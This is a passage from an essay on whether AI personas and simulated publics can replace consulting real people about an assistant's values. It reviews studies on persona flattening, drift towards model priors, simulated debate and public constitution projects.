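The company may also want to know what people do with its assistant, for example how often teachers check its answers. Even a chatbot that repeated every interview exactly could get this wrong, because people often misreport their own behaviour. Bernard and colleagues reviewed studies that compared people's reports with records or observation, and concluded that "about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way". That is a loose average over very different subjects. In one study, 192 of 205 British government employees who had taken no sick leave reported this correctly, but only 74 of the 228 who had taken some gave the right figure.

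Many such errors lean towards what people consider normal or respectable, so interviewing more people would do less to cancel them out than if they were random. Of 736 Americans who had neither registered nor voted in the 1976 election, 217 said they had voted, while only 27 of 1,417 actual voters said they had not.

In another experiment, Kronenfeld and Armstrong asked people who had recently attended a talk what colour the chalkboard was. It was blue, but most said green, the colour of every other chalkboard on campus. When the experimenter insisted that they might be mistaken, the people who had said blue stuck to their answer, while most who had said green quickly backed down. An interviewer can press people in this way to find out whether they remember something or are assuming it, but a chatbot has only the word "green" in the transcript.

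Shared assumptions can also distort the consensus model's results, since people may agree because they remember the same event or because they all assume the same thing. Before publishing the full model, Romney and Weller tested a related idea on Bernard and colleagues' own data, in *Predicting informant accuracy from patterns of recall among individuals*. Bernard and colleagues found the results encouraging but noted that this work could separate better informants from worse ones without showing how accurate even the better ones were.

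To learn about teachers' habits, then, the company would often do better to consult its usage records than interviews with teachers or a chatbot built from those interviews. But it has no record of what a nurse thinks the assistant should tell a teenager. Bernard and colleagues observe that there is no external fact to check a stated attitude against, so if someone says she believes something and is not lying, "that's the end of it". Nobody else can supply the nurse's answer or correct it from usage records.

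## How simulated publics compare with real ones

A company that can't reach enough people might build a simulated public instead. It could write personas that match the census mix of ages, regions and education levels, then have them answer its question about teenagers or debate it with one another. This would require no interviews, and the simulated public could be any size.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated publics of this kind with real ones in South Korea. The researchers, from KAIST and Seoul National University, compared personas' answers with two national surveys, and their debates with those of a citizens' panel on nuclear power held in 2017.

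### Korean personas and Korean citizens

The surveys used 640 ready-made personas, with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona had a short life story as well as demographic facts. Six language models played the personas, which chose privately between two policies on each of eight questions. The table gives the results for the main model, GPT-6-sol, with and without personas.

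| Share preferring the first policy to the second | Real respondents | Personas | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection, or economic growth | 68% | 90% | 100% |
| Stronger penalties for polluters, or voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | 18% |
| Adapting to climate change, or expanding renewables | 70% | 97% | 1% |
| Solar and wind technology, or recycling technology | 51% | 12% | 100% |
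| Flexible work for parents, or higher parental-leave pay | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| More childcare, or a better curriculum | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Tax benefits for families, or cash | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Easier home loans, or more homes reserved for families | 53% | 98% | 49% |

Real opinion was fairly evenly divided on most of these questions, but on six of them at least 88% of the personas chose the same policy. Within demographic groups, such as women or people over 60, the personas' answers were off by an average of 29 percentage points. Each of the other five models was off by at least 23 points when errors were averaged by question.

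The personas were also unreliable at showing which groups favoured a policy more. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference 10 times. For example, women chose the environment over growth more often than men in both the survey and the simulation. But 32% of personas over 60 favoured stronger penalties, the lowest share of any simulated age group, while 53% of real people over 60 did, slightly more than real people in their twenties.

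The near-unanimity partly explains this count. If 99% of one group and 100% of another choose the same policy, the direction of the difference means very little. But on the penalties question, the personas were divided enough for a fair comparison, and they still matched only 10 of 22 differences.

The real respondents had ranked their top choices from longer lists, so the two-way choice might have been an unfair test of the model. Jang and colleagues therefore gave the personas the original questionnaires, and the errors were about as large. On three environmental questions, the personas' answers also varied much less than real people's. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two personas.

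Adding a life story to the personas didn't make them more accurate. The average error per question was 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with the life story too. American personas differed from Pew Research Center surveys by 33 points, so the problem isn't specific to Korea.

Models may contain more information about group differences than their personas' answers show. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how a particular group had answered. On 382 differences too large to be sampling noise, the models got the direction right 79% to 83% of the time, counting an answer left at the national figure as half right. A simple statistical model that used each group's past departures from the national figure got 77%. Imam founded a company that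 sells simulations, but these results are for competitors' models. The approach also needs a national result, and nobody has one for the company's question about teenagers.

### Debating without hearing anyone

Jang and colleagues next put the personas in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each persona read the discussion so far and spoke once in each of three rounds. After every round, it privately answered the survey question again. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides. Seven questions had enough personas on both sides, and on six of them the even split became a clear majority.

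Readers of the transcripts would probably conclude that some agents had persuaded others. To test whether they had, the researchers ran the same groups as "sealed monologues", in which each agent still spoke three times and answered the same surveys but saw only its own earlier remarks.

Groups of six agents split in nearly the same way after debates as after sealed monologues. On whether to put the environment before growth, an average of 5.7 agents chose the environment in both cases. On housing, the averages were 5.7 after debates and 5.55 after monologues. Across the six models, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in debates, compared with 39% to 44% in monologues.

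Hearing the other agents made some difference. Individual groups' results differed more between a debate and a monologue than between two runs of the same monologue, by about a third of an agent for GPT-6-sol. Most of the extra difference came from the question about penalties, where the personas were most divided. The experiment shows that an agent's change of side is poor evidence that another agent's argument caused it. It doesn't show how far people would have differed from the agents, because people can also change their minds by thinking alone, and no human participants did a sealed monologue.

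Adding a single line to the instructions, which reminded each agent of its own survey answer before it first spoke, had a much larger effect. The share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero. In the other models, the share fell from between 40% and 49% to between 1% and 15%. A company could therefore report that debate changed the minds of about half its simulated public, or of no one, depending on a design choice that few readers of the result would notice.

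The quality of the discussion did not reveal this problem. Two other models rated the debates as respectful and increasingly responsive to earlier points. They rated groups in which nobody changed sides at least as highly as the others on everything except concern for the common good.

Agents may depend more on one another in other tasks. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the answers that real people had brought to a group discussion of a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. With a DeepSeek model in its ordinary chat mode, 87% of groups reached full agreement when agents could see each other's messages, compared with 31% when they could not. In reasoning mode, the figures were 100% and 91%. The results may differ from those of the Korean chat agents because the puzzle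 allows many combinations of cards, so agents rarely agree by chance, whereas the Korean agents had only two policies to choose from.

Agents in both modes still agreed more often than people did. In the 45 groups where every human participant had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. The agents could agree and still be wrong. After Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

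### The Shin-Kori panel

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A deliberative poll surveys a panel of citizens, gives them information and time for discussion, and surveys them again. The organisers published individual records from the first survey, so Jang and colleagues could build agents from 498 real respondents, whom they chose to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age.

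The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
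| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

Across the six models, initial support among the agents ranged from 29% to 89%, although they represented the same people. After the debates, all six models had a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel had a clear majority for resuming it. A government that relied on any of the models would have got the panel's answer wrong, and comparing several would have made it more confident in that mistaken result because they all agreed.

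The real panel's steady percentages leave out undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at first to 3.3% after the discussions. As a result, support for resuming construction rose from about 37% of the whole panel to about 57%. A simulation that captured only the balance between the two sides would have missed the main change, which was that about a third of the panel made up their minds. When the researchers let agents reserve judgment, between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model.

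The models identified the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of the 21 pairs of groups that differed by more than five points in the real survey, such as supporters of different parties. They did far better than the personas did on the eight policy questions, perhaps because each agent's record named the party the person supported. But the models' estimates for each group were off by an average of 10 to 32 points.

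All six models could state the poll's real outcome when asked directly. To see whether this knowledge affected the debates, the researchers gave the plant a fictional name. No model came more than two points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away.

Agents also read an argument against their current position, and its stated source varied. With no source given, 75% of GPT-6-sol agents switched sides. That fell to 34% when the argument was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant, but rose to 93% when it was attributed to the agent itself. Public discussion is supposed to expose people to one another's reasons, but these agents were least likely to switch when they were told a reason came from another participant.

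### Whether interviews would help

The Shin-Kori agents were given only each person's age, sex, province, occupation and political party. An interview might also have revealed that someone lived near the plant, worked for one of its suppliers or had become afraid of nuclear power after Fukushima. The simulated discussion was also much more limited than the real one, which lasted three days and included expert presentations, questions and moderators. The study therefore shows that real demographic records are not enough, but it does not show what interviews would add.

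Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys together removed about half of a typical distortion in a simulated sample, but their simulated people answered without talking to each other. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of discussion. It compared agents with 2,788 people in the United States who had held discussions in groups of four. Each participant gave a private opinion with written reasons, posted a short message, and chatted with the other three one at a time. The researchers then built an agent for each person from their demographics, opinion, reasons and first post, and had the agents repeat the discussion.

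The spread of private opinion within human groups shrank by an average of 0.10 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.34 among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. One participant was certain that the mainstream news media did a bad job and still thought so in the last round, but the agent with that person's words in its instructions ended up certain that the media did a good job.

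Chuang and colleagues found that these agents moved too far towards their partners' views, nearly the opposite of the Korean result. A few sentences of a person's reasoning evidently did not prevent this. Training the model on other people's discussions reduced the shrinkage to 0.06 points, closer to the human figure, but the agents still got wrong who changed their mind and by how much.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tested agents with personas based on real people's priorities. Groups of five agents discussed 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had covered, rating statements about each topic and ranking policies before and after talking. Without personas, the agents began with about a third of the human participants' diversity. Flechtner then sorted the assembly members' survey answers on each topic into five clusters and wrote a persona from each. Agents with these personas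 began with more diversity than people did, scoring 27.7 against a human average of 18.8, presumably because five contrasting types differ more than five ordinary citizens do.

Even with the added diversity, the agents' discussions developed differently from human ones. In the assemblies, people's policy rankings converged, and their views on the underlying considerations did too, though to a lesser extent. The agents' views on the considerations converged, but their rankings did not. This was a pilot with 60 discussions on three topics, so it is weak evidence about personas in general.

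None of these researchers interviewed people at length, had them deliberate, and then put agents built from their transcripts through the same discussion. That experiment would show whether building agents from interviews makes their answers change during deliberation the way people's do. As a control, each agent would write a monologue without seeing the others'.

### Flattened groups

The near-unanimous Korean personas are an example of flattening, in which a model portrays the members of a group as more alike than they are. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied flattening in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities, including Black women, people over 58 and people with impaired vision, and asked them open questions such as what their life in American society was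 like. They also put the same questions to four models 100 times for each identity.

On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than people did. When the researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. For instance, when asked to speak as non-binary people, models repeatedly described others ignoring their pronouns. Real participants gave more varied answers, and one used both "he" and "they". Making the models' word choices more random did not fix this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

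These models date from 2023, but newer work with far more information about each person has found a similar pattern. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a set of studies in which simulations varied less than the people they imitated on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that richer data made those simulations more varied but did not make them match individuals' exact answers.

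Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way developers train models. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that actually comes next, which they think discourages less common answers. This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 60% of the people in some training text favour a policy and 40% oppose it. If the model gives "favour" a probability of p, its average penalty is

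−0.6 × log(p) − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is 0.6. A model that had learned perfectly would reproduce the division of opinion. Later training, in which developers reward the kinds of answer they want from an assistant, may do more to narrow the range, and Wang and colleagues suspect this of the GPT models.

A simulation can also hide differences of opinion by always giving the most likely answer. If 55% of men and 65% of women favour a policy, such a simulation will show everyone in favour and no difference between the sexes. Jang and colleagues ran their main survey this way, but the error stayed at 31 points when they let the model's answers vary, so the model's own probabilities must have been too extreme.

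Some models also portray a group as outsiders imagine it. Wang and colleagues asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to, and found that models' answers often resembled these imitations more than the group's own answers. When GPT-4 answered as a person with impaired vision, it explained its views on immigration partly by its inability to see pictures of crowds at the border. The researchers argue that text that names a group is often written about its members by other people. This might be one reason personas of older Koreans misjudged older Koreans' opinions, though nobody has tested that.

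Flattening explains why simulated opinion is too uniform, but not why the simulated majority so often differs from the real one. A slight majority of real Koreans preferred tax benefits to cash, but 89% of the personas chose cash. If the model had only exaggerated the real majority, nearly all the personas would have chosen tax benefits.

### Drift towards the model's prior

A model's default views can push a whole simulated public in one direction. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) showed this early on in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, using 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas. Agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, and regularly rated how serious each problem was. A third agent, told only "You are an American", represented the model's default view.

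The default agent kept its position, and the partisans gradually moved towards that position even when the default agent was absent from the debate. Republican agents became more moderate when they talked only to each other, whereas in an experiment in England, like-minded groups of Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised.

The researchers then changed the model's default by training it on 2,000 answers from a Republican persona, and reran the debates with the original descriptions. The agents' views, including the Democrats', shifted in the Republican direction. The models were much weaker than today's, but the result is good evidence that the underlying model caused the drift.

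On most questions, the Korean debates also ended with similar results whether the groups had started unanimous or evenly divided. But they did not drift towards the answer the model gave without a persona. With no persona, GPT-6-sol almost always put renewables ahead of adapting to climate change. Its Korean personas preferred adaptation, and their debates ended with nearly all six agents on that side. The prior that matters is therefore the model's prediction of how a person who fits the description would answer, and a company can't discover it by prompting the model without a persona.

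A shared prior also makes it easy for simulated participants to agree. In 1,000 simulated discussions about governing groups of AI agents, Anthis and colleagues found that participants always agreed by the earliest point at which the discussion could end. The researchers switched to discussions about dividing budgets, partly to create some disagreement. The similar opinions that agents wrote on Habermolt may have the same cause, even though those agents represented real users.

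### Simulated debate as a source of arguments

Defenders of simulated debates can argue that they are useful for finding arguments, even if they don't predict opinion. A company deciding its rule on teenagers wants to know what people might say for and against it, and an argument can be worth considering even if few people hold it. Jang and colleagues think this use is more promising than prediction. Their agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end of a debate, and 76% gave reasons for both sides.

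These counts show that the agents produced varied arguments, but not that they produced the ones that matter to people. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test this, because their surveys recorded people's opinions but not their reasons. To test it properly, researchers could first collect reasons from a large and varied group of real people, then measure how many of those reasons appear in a simulated debate, paying particular attention to the rare ones, which flattening is most likely to remove. They could also show people the simulated arguments that match none of the collected reasons and ask whether anyone on that side would make them.

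The debate would also have to do better than simpler methods. A company could ask a model to list the arguments on each side, or run sealed monologues, which the judges rated at least as highly as the debates for the quality of their reasons. The company may not need demographic personas either. Wang and colleagues found that giving GPT-4 invented people with details such as a cat named George produced at least as much variety in its answers as labels for race, gender or age. A company could collect arguments that way without presenting any of them as the view of nurses or parents.

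## Why eliciting values for AI is a special case

Researchers could show how badly simulated publics did on nuclear power and parental leave because real people had already answered the same questions. Fewer such answers exist on how an AI system should behave, but AI companies have begun to collect them. Their attempts show what asking people involves and why values for AI are harder to elicit than opinions on most other subjects.

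### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. Its staff wrote the list used in 2023. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, then asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the replies into a second constitution and trained a model on it.

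Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. In all, 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The sample resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not balance it by race, which their survey company did not track. They also excluded anyone who had not recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier account of the project, explains that without this screening, people in the pilots were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The screening made the replies more usable, but it also meant that a mother who had never heard of chatbots could not help write the rules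 for one her son used every day.

Moderators then cut the statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense and insults. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. That reason is already out of date, since AI agents can now send messages themselves.

To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted participants into two groups, A and B, by how they voted. The score multiplies the estimated chances that a member of each group agrees with a statement:

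consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. If both groups supported it equally, 85% of each had to agree, since 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. A rule about teenagers that 60% of each group supported would score only 0.36. The method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it leaves contested questions to the company. For instance, it excluded both a statement that AI should put the common good before individual liberty and the opposite statement. The researchers, not the public, set the cut-off, and they chose it so that the new constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

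About half the concepts in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on serving people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic's warned against bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other declined to answer.

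The researchers also gave both models questions from American opinion polls. The model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans than the other model's, whatever the Americans' politics. Huang and colleagues think this happened because that model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles about impartiality. So people may want an assistant that does not share their opinions. A simulation could therefore predict a nurse's views on immigration perfectly without showing whether she wants an assistant to express views on the subject.

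The project had no direct measure of how faithfully a model followed its constitution. The researchers also trained both models on the same set of prompts. Anthropic later called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. Someone who voted for a principle could not find out whether it had any effect.

### Later attempts to ask people

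OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, with a third of the participants in the United States. They could write in their own language but had to be able to read English, which ruled out most of the world's population. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

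OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI proposed changes based on these disagreements and adopted some of them. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes affected OpenAI's guidelines on political content.

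OpenAI deferred or rejected other proposals, partly because of risks that people could not see from single prompts, such as large-scale political persuasion aimed at individuals. It also noted that participants had, for example, considered erotica without weighing it against children's safety. A body that consults people may reject what they ask for, and OpenAI did publish its reasons. But it never showed participants the proposals it had derived from their answers, so they could not object that it had misunderstood them. The company acknowledges that only going back to people would have settled whether it had.

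Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reached many more people. In December 2025, Claude users in 159 countries talked to an AI interviewer in 70 languages. They discussed what they wanted from AI, whether it had delivered and what scared them, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. The interviewer also asked what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand. daily.dev's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common kind of answer, at 19%, was about excelling at work.

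The interviews left out people who did not use Claude, including those who avoid AI because they distrust it. They asked about hopes and fears but did not ask anyone to choose between rules. The answers could help Anthropic decide which problems to work on, but knowing that people want emotional support and fear dependence is not enough to decide what Claude should tell a lonely teenager.

A fourth project, *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), derived principles from two existing collections instead of conducting new interviews. In one, people had compared pairs of AI answers and explained in writing why they preferred one. In the other, people had described how they thought AI should behave in general. A language model rewrote these remarks as principles. The researchers' program then grouped similar principles, had a model summarise each group, and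 selected ten.

They make a persuasive case for using people's explanations, since choices alone can be misread. In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both AI answers politely ask what this means. The annotator prefers the longer one, having found the shorter one snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the sentence in English. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that people like detail.

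Of 51 people who compared the resulting constitution with one derived from choices alone, 41 preferred it for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. The alternative was weak, though, because it consisted almost entirely of advice on style, such as using clear paragraphs. The study did not compare either constitution with one written by developers. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no overall preference for either constitution's principles.

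The researchers used the principles to train a small model, but they did not seek approval of the result from the people whose remarks they had used. Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as candidates that the people concerned should discuss and ratify before any developer uses them. The company with 200 interviews could use the same method to draft principles from its transcripts, but it would still have to show the draft to the interviewees.

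### Views that people have not formed

Pollsters often ask people about things they have barely considered, but the problem is worse with AI. Many people have never used an AI assistant for anything personal, and even those who have may not have wondered how it should treat somebody else's child. The confused participants in Anthropic's pilots had been asked for rules about something they hardly knew.

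Agreement on general principles can hide conflicts between them. In its survey of Americans, Anthropic found broad consensus on most questions about AI, with people differing mainly in how strongly they felt. A nurse may readily agree that an AI assistant should respect privacy and protect children. Those principles conflict when a teenager asks the assistant to keep a secret, which makes it hard to decide how the assistant should respond.

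The values people mention also depend on how researchers ask. When Bell and colleagues searched their two collections for words related to various themes, fairness came up in 0.7% of the explanations for preferring one AI answer to another, but in 11.5% of the general descriptions of how AI should behave. For safety, the figures were 2.5% and 10.7%. Different people wrote the explanations and the descriptions, but the pattern makes sense because few ordinary chatbot exchanges raise a question of fairness. Someone who relied only on reactions to everyday answers would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone cares about fairness.

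If the nurse has no view yet, there is no view for a simulation to reproduce. Researchers could still ask her the question and check whether her persona gave the same answer, but she might have made up her answer on the spot and would abandon it after hearing from a frightened teenager. Many members of the Korean nuclear panel decided only during the poll, so transcripts made beforehand could not have shown which side they would choose.

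Quick surveys also collect hasty opinions, and OpenAI lists the lack of time for deliberation among the limitations of its own exercise. A defender of simulation might argue that most consultations share this weakness, but researchers can give survey participants more information and ask them again.

### Rules for people nobody asked

Mistakes in market research can reduce a company's sales, but when an AI company misjudges what people want from its assistant, the resulting rule applies to everyone who uses it, and often to others as well. The 1,002 Americans on Polis resembled the American public in several ways, but Claude has users in at least 159 countries. A Kenyan father might have quite different expectations about what an AI assistant should tell his daughter, and even a perfectly representative American sample would not reveal them.

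Legislation also binds people who were never polled, but voters can remove the legislators, and courts have to apply the law in public. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, because both apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw and may decide them against the public's wishes. A judge gives reasons that later courts can examine, but a teenager who gets bad advice from an assistant in a private conversation may never learn that it was following a rule.

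OpenAI's partial answer is to let users adjust how its models behave. This could make the default matter less to an adult who wants a blunter assistant, but it does little for the teenager's mother, who is not the user and cannot change the settings. OpenAI itself says defaults are powerful and wants the public's help in setting them.

Simulation makes the difficulty worse by hiding who has not been consulted. A company that has heard from nobody in Kenya may notice the gap in its list of participants. If it generates Kenyan personas to fill the gap, the list will look complete.

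### Asking a model what its own values should be

An AI company that consults personas about its assistant may be running them on the same model it is about to change. The model's existing tendencies then affect the report of what people want, and the company uses that report to train the next model. This feedback doesn't arise when a company uses simulated customers to choose a shampoo, because changing the shampoo doesn't change the simulation.

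A simple calculation shows what could happen. Suppose that 30% of people support a rule and 70% oppose it, and that the transcripts reflect this accurately. The model's prior puts support at 80%. If w is the weight the personas give to the transcripts, the reported support is

report = w × transcripts + (1 − w) × prior

If the transcripts (30% in favour) and the model's prior (80% in favour) get equal weight, the personas report 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55% support. The company sees a majority in favour, adopts the rule, and trains its next model on the report, which makes the new prior 55%. When the company repeats the exercise with the same transcripts, reported support falls to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 55% = 42.5%.

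| Round | Prior, if transcripts cover the rule | Report, if transcripts cover the rule | Report, if transcripts are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% | 80% |
| 2 | 55% | 42.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 36.3% | 80% |
| 4 | 36.3% | 33.1% | 80% |

Where the transcripts cover the rule, the error halves each round and the reported support approaches the true 30%. But the company has already adopted a rule that most people oppose, and may have no reason to run a second round. If the personas gave the transcripts a weight of only 0.2, the first report would be 70%, and the reports would wrongly show majority support for four rounds.

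When the transcripts contain nothing about a question, w is zero, so the report repeats the prior and training on the report leaves the prior unchanged. The rule about teenagers is an example, because no interviewer asked about it. The company could run the exercise a hundred times and get 80% each time, which might look like strong confirmation.

The calculation assumes that real opinion doesn't change, but people who use an assistant every day may come to accept how it behaves. Suppose that in each round real support moves a tenth of the way towards the latest report, and the company interviews people again. With equal weights, the reports and real support would converge at about 34.5%. The final report would be accurate, partly because the model's original error had changed people's minds.

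Real models do not store opinions as percentages, nobody knows how much weight a persona gives to a transcript, and training on a report would not make the prior match it exactly. But the prior does influence personas. In debates, simulated partisans drifted towards the model's default views. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, found that the values of 106 models formed a narrow cluster unlike any national population and often persisted despite attempts to correct them. A company could break the direct loop by running its personas on a competitor's model, but since models' values are so similar, that model might well have a similar prior.

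There is already some circularity when companies ask real people. OpenAI applied the Spec using a model that had been trained on human preference data. OpenAI accepts that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, much of which is open to interpretation. The 80% agreement may therefore be due partly to the model having learned what people like, and only partly to the Spec reflecting it. OpenAI's automated method for proposing changes used the same model to test whether each change brought the Spec closer to people's rankings.

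Similarly, Claude interviewed Anthropic's users about AI and sorted their answers into categories. If it tended to treat complaints about dependence as requests for better support, the totals would reflect that. In both projects, however, people had given their own answers, so someone could check the model's work against them. OpenAI published its data for others to use. When personas answer a question that no person has been asked, there are no human answers to check theirs against.

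### How well models guess what people value

The toy calculation used an invented prior. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, provide some evidence of what real priors are like. They asked language models questions from a 2022 survey about values for AI, which 607 people representative of the US population and 140 AI practitioners had answered. They tested 23 models for consistency, compared 15 with the human answers, and studied the eight most consistent in depth.

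In one task, the eight models each chose the five most important of 12 values. Their combined top five were fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability, the same five that practitioners chose. The public's top five included performance (how well the system works) instead of fairness. The public ranked performance second, but no model put it in its top five.

| Task | Correlation with the US public | Correlation with AI practitioners |
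|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most important values | 0.37 to 0.53 | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Rating values in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.79 |
| Choosing between conflicting values | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.88 |

The models were clearly closer to practitioners than to the public only in the first task, which had just 12 values to rank. In the second, three of the eight models were closer to the public. In the third, the public and the practitioners largely agreed with each other, so the models could match both.

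Yamani and colleagues then had the models rank concrete software requirements, and some of the rankings did not match the priorities the models had stated. Models that had tended to favour fairness and privacy over performance now ranked performance first or second in three of the four settings. A company that asks its personas which values matter could get a different answer from one that asks them to choose between two designs.

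Another limitation is that the study asked the models for their own choices, and they might have done better at predicting the public's. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and newer models have replaced those in the study. Still, the results suggest that a persona's prior may be closer to the values of the people who build AI than to those of the people who use it.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested whether a model could do better with plenty of material about a person. Twenty people, mostly in their early twenties, chatted for about a month with a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, sending an average of 159 messages each. A model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-question survey of general values, such as tradition, achievement and security. The participants had completed the same survey themselves.

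On a six-point scale, the model gave exactly the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Its value scores correlated with people's own at about 0.58. When participants saw two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Yet 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

Some of the errors arose because the model took silence about a topic as a sign that the person did not care about it, whereas in the toy calculation silence left the model's prior in place. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6 in importance, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the model's explanation that this was not something he thought about, he began to agree. Another participant rated caring for nature 6, and the model gave it 2. A nurse who never mentioned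 privacy, perhaps because she took it for granted, could end up with a persona that would trade it away.

The man's reaction shows a risk in asking people to check their own personas, because a fluent explanation can persuade them to accept a mistake about themselves. But a few participants preferred the model's chart for good reasons. One realised that she had misread some of the survey questions, and another thought that she had picked too many answers in the middle of the scale. People's own reports can also be wrong, and Yun and colleagues could not always tell whether the mistake was in the report or the chart. The study had only 20 participants, recruited through personal and professional networks, so it cannot show how common these reactions are. It also measured general values, and a person's score for security would not reveal what she wants an assistant to do when a teenager confides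 in it.

### Developers may guess worse

Defenders of simulation can reply that an AI company has to give its assistant some values, and that a handful of employees usually choose them. In its policy memo on the 2023 project, Anthropic acknowledged that a small number of developers set the values of AI models and that the public has little opportunity to contribute. If those developers guess that 80% of people support a rule when only 30% do, a simulation that reports 55% still wrongly indicates majority support, but its error is half as large as theirs.

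Some evidence suggests that developers' own views are a poor guide to what the public values. The practitioners in the 2022 survey left performance out of their top five, though the public ranked it second, and about half the concepts in Anthropic's constitution and the public's version did not overlap. A chatbot built from 200 interviews might well have alerted Anthropic's staff to the needs of users with disabilities, if some interviewees had mentioned them.

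This is a good argument for letting transcripts correct the staff's assumptions, but it is much weaker on questions the transcripts don't cover. If the model's prior resembles the views of AI practitioners, a persona that relies on it may give the staff something close to their own opinion, presented as a nurse's. The staff would know if they were guessing themselves, but they could easily mistake the persona's answer for evidence of what nurses want.

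None of these studies directly compares simulation with staff guesswork. Yamani and colleagues recorded what practitioners valued but did not ask them to predict what the public would choose. A company could make the comparison by having its staff and its personas each predict the results of a survey on new questions about its assistant, then running the survey and comparing the errors. Until it does, it can't know whether its personas would have improved on the staff's guess about teenagers or just repeated it.

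## What personas may do before, beside and in place of consultation

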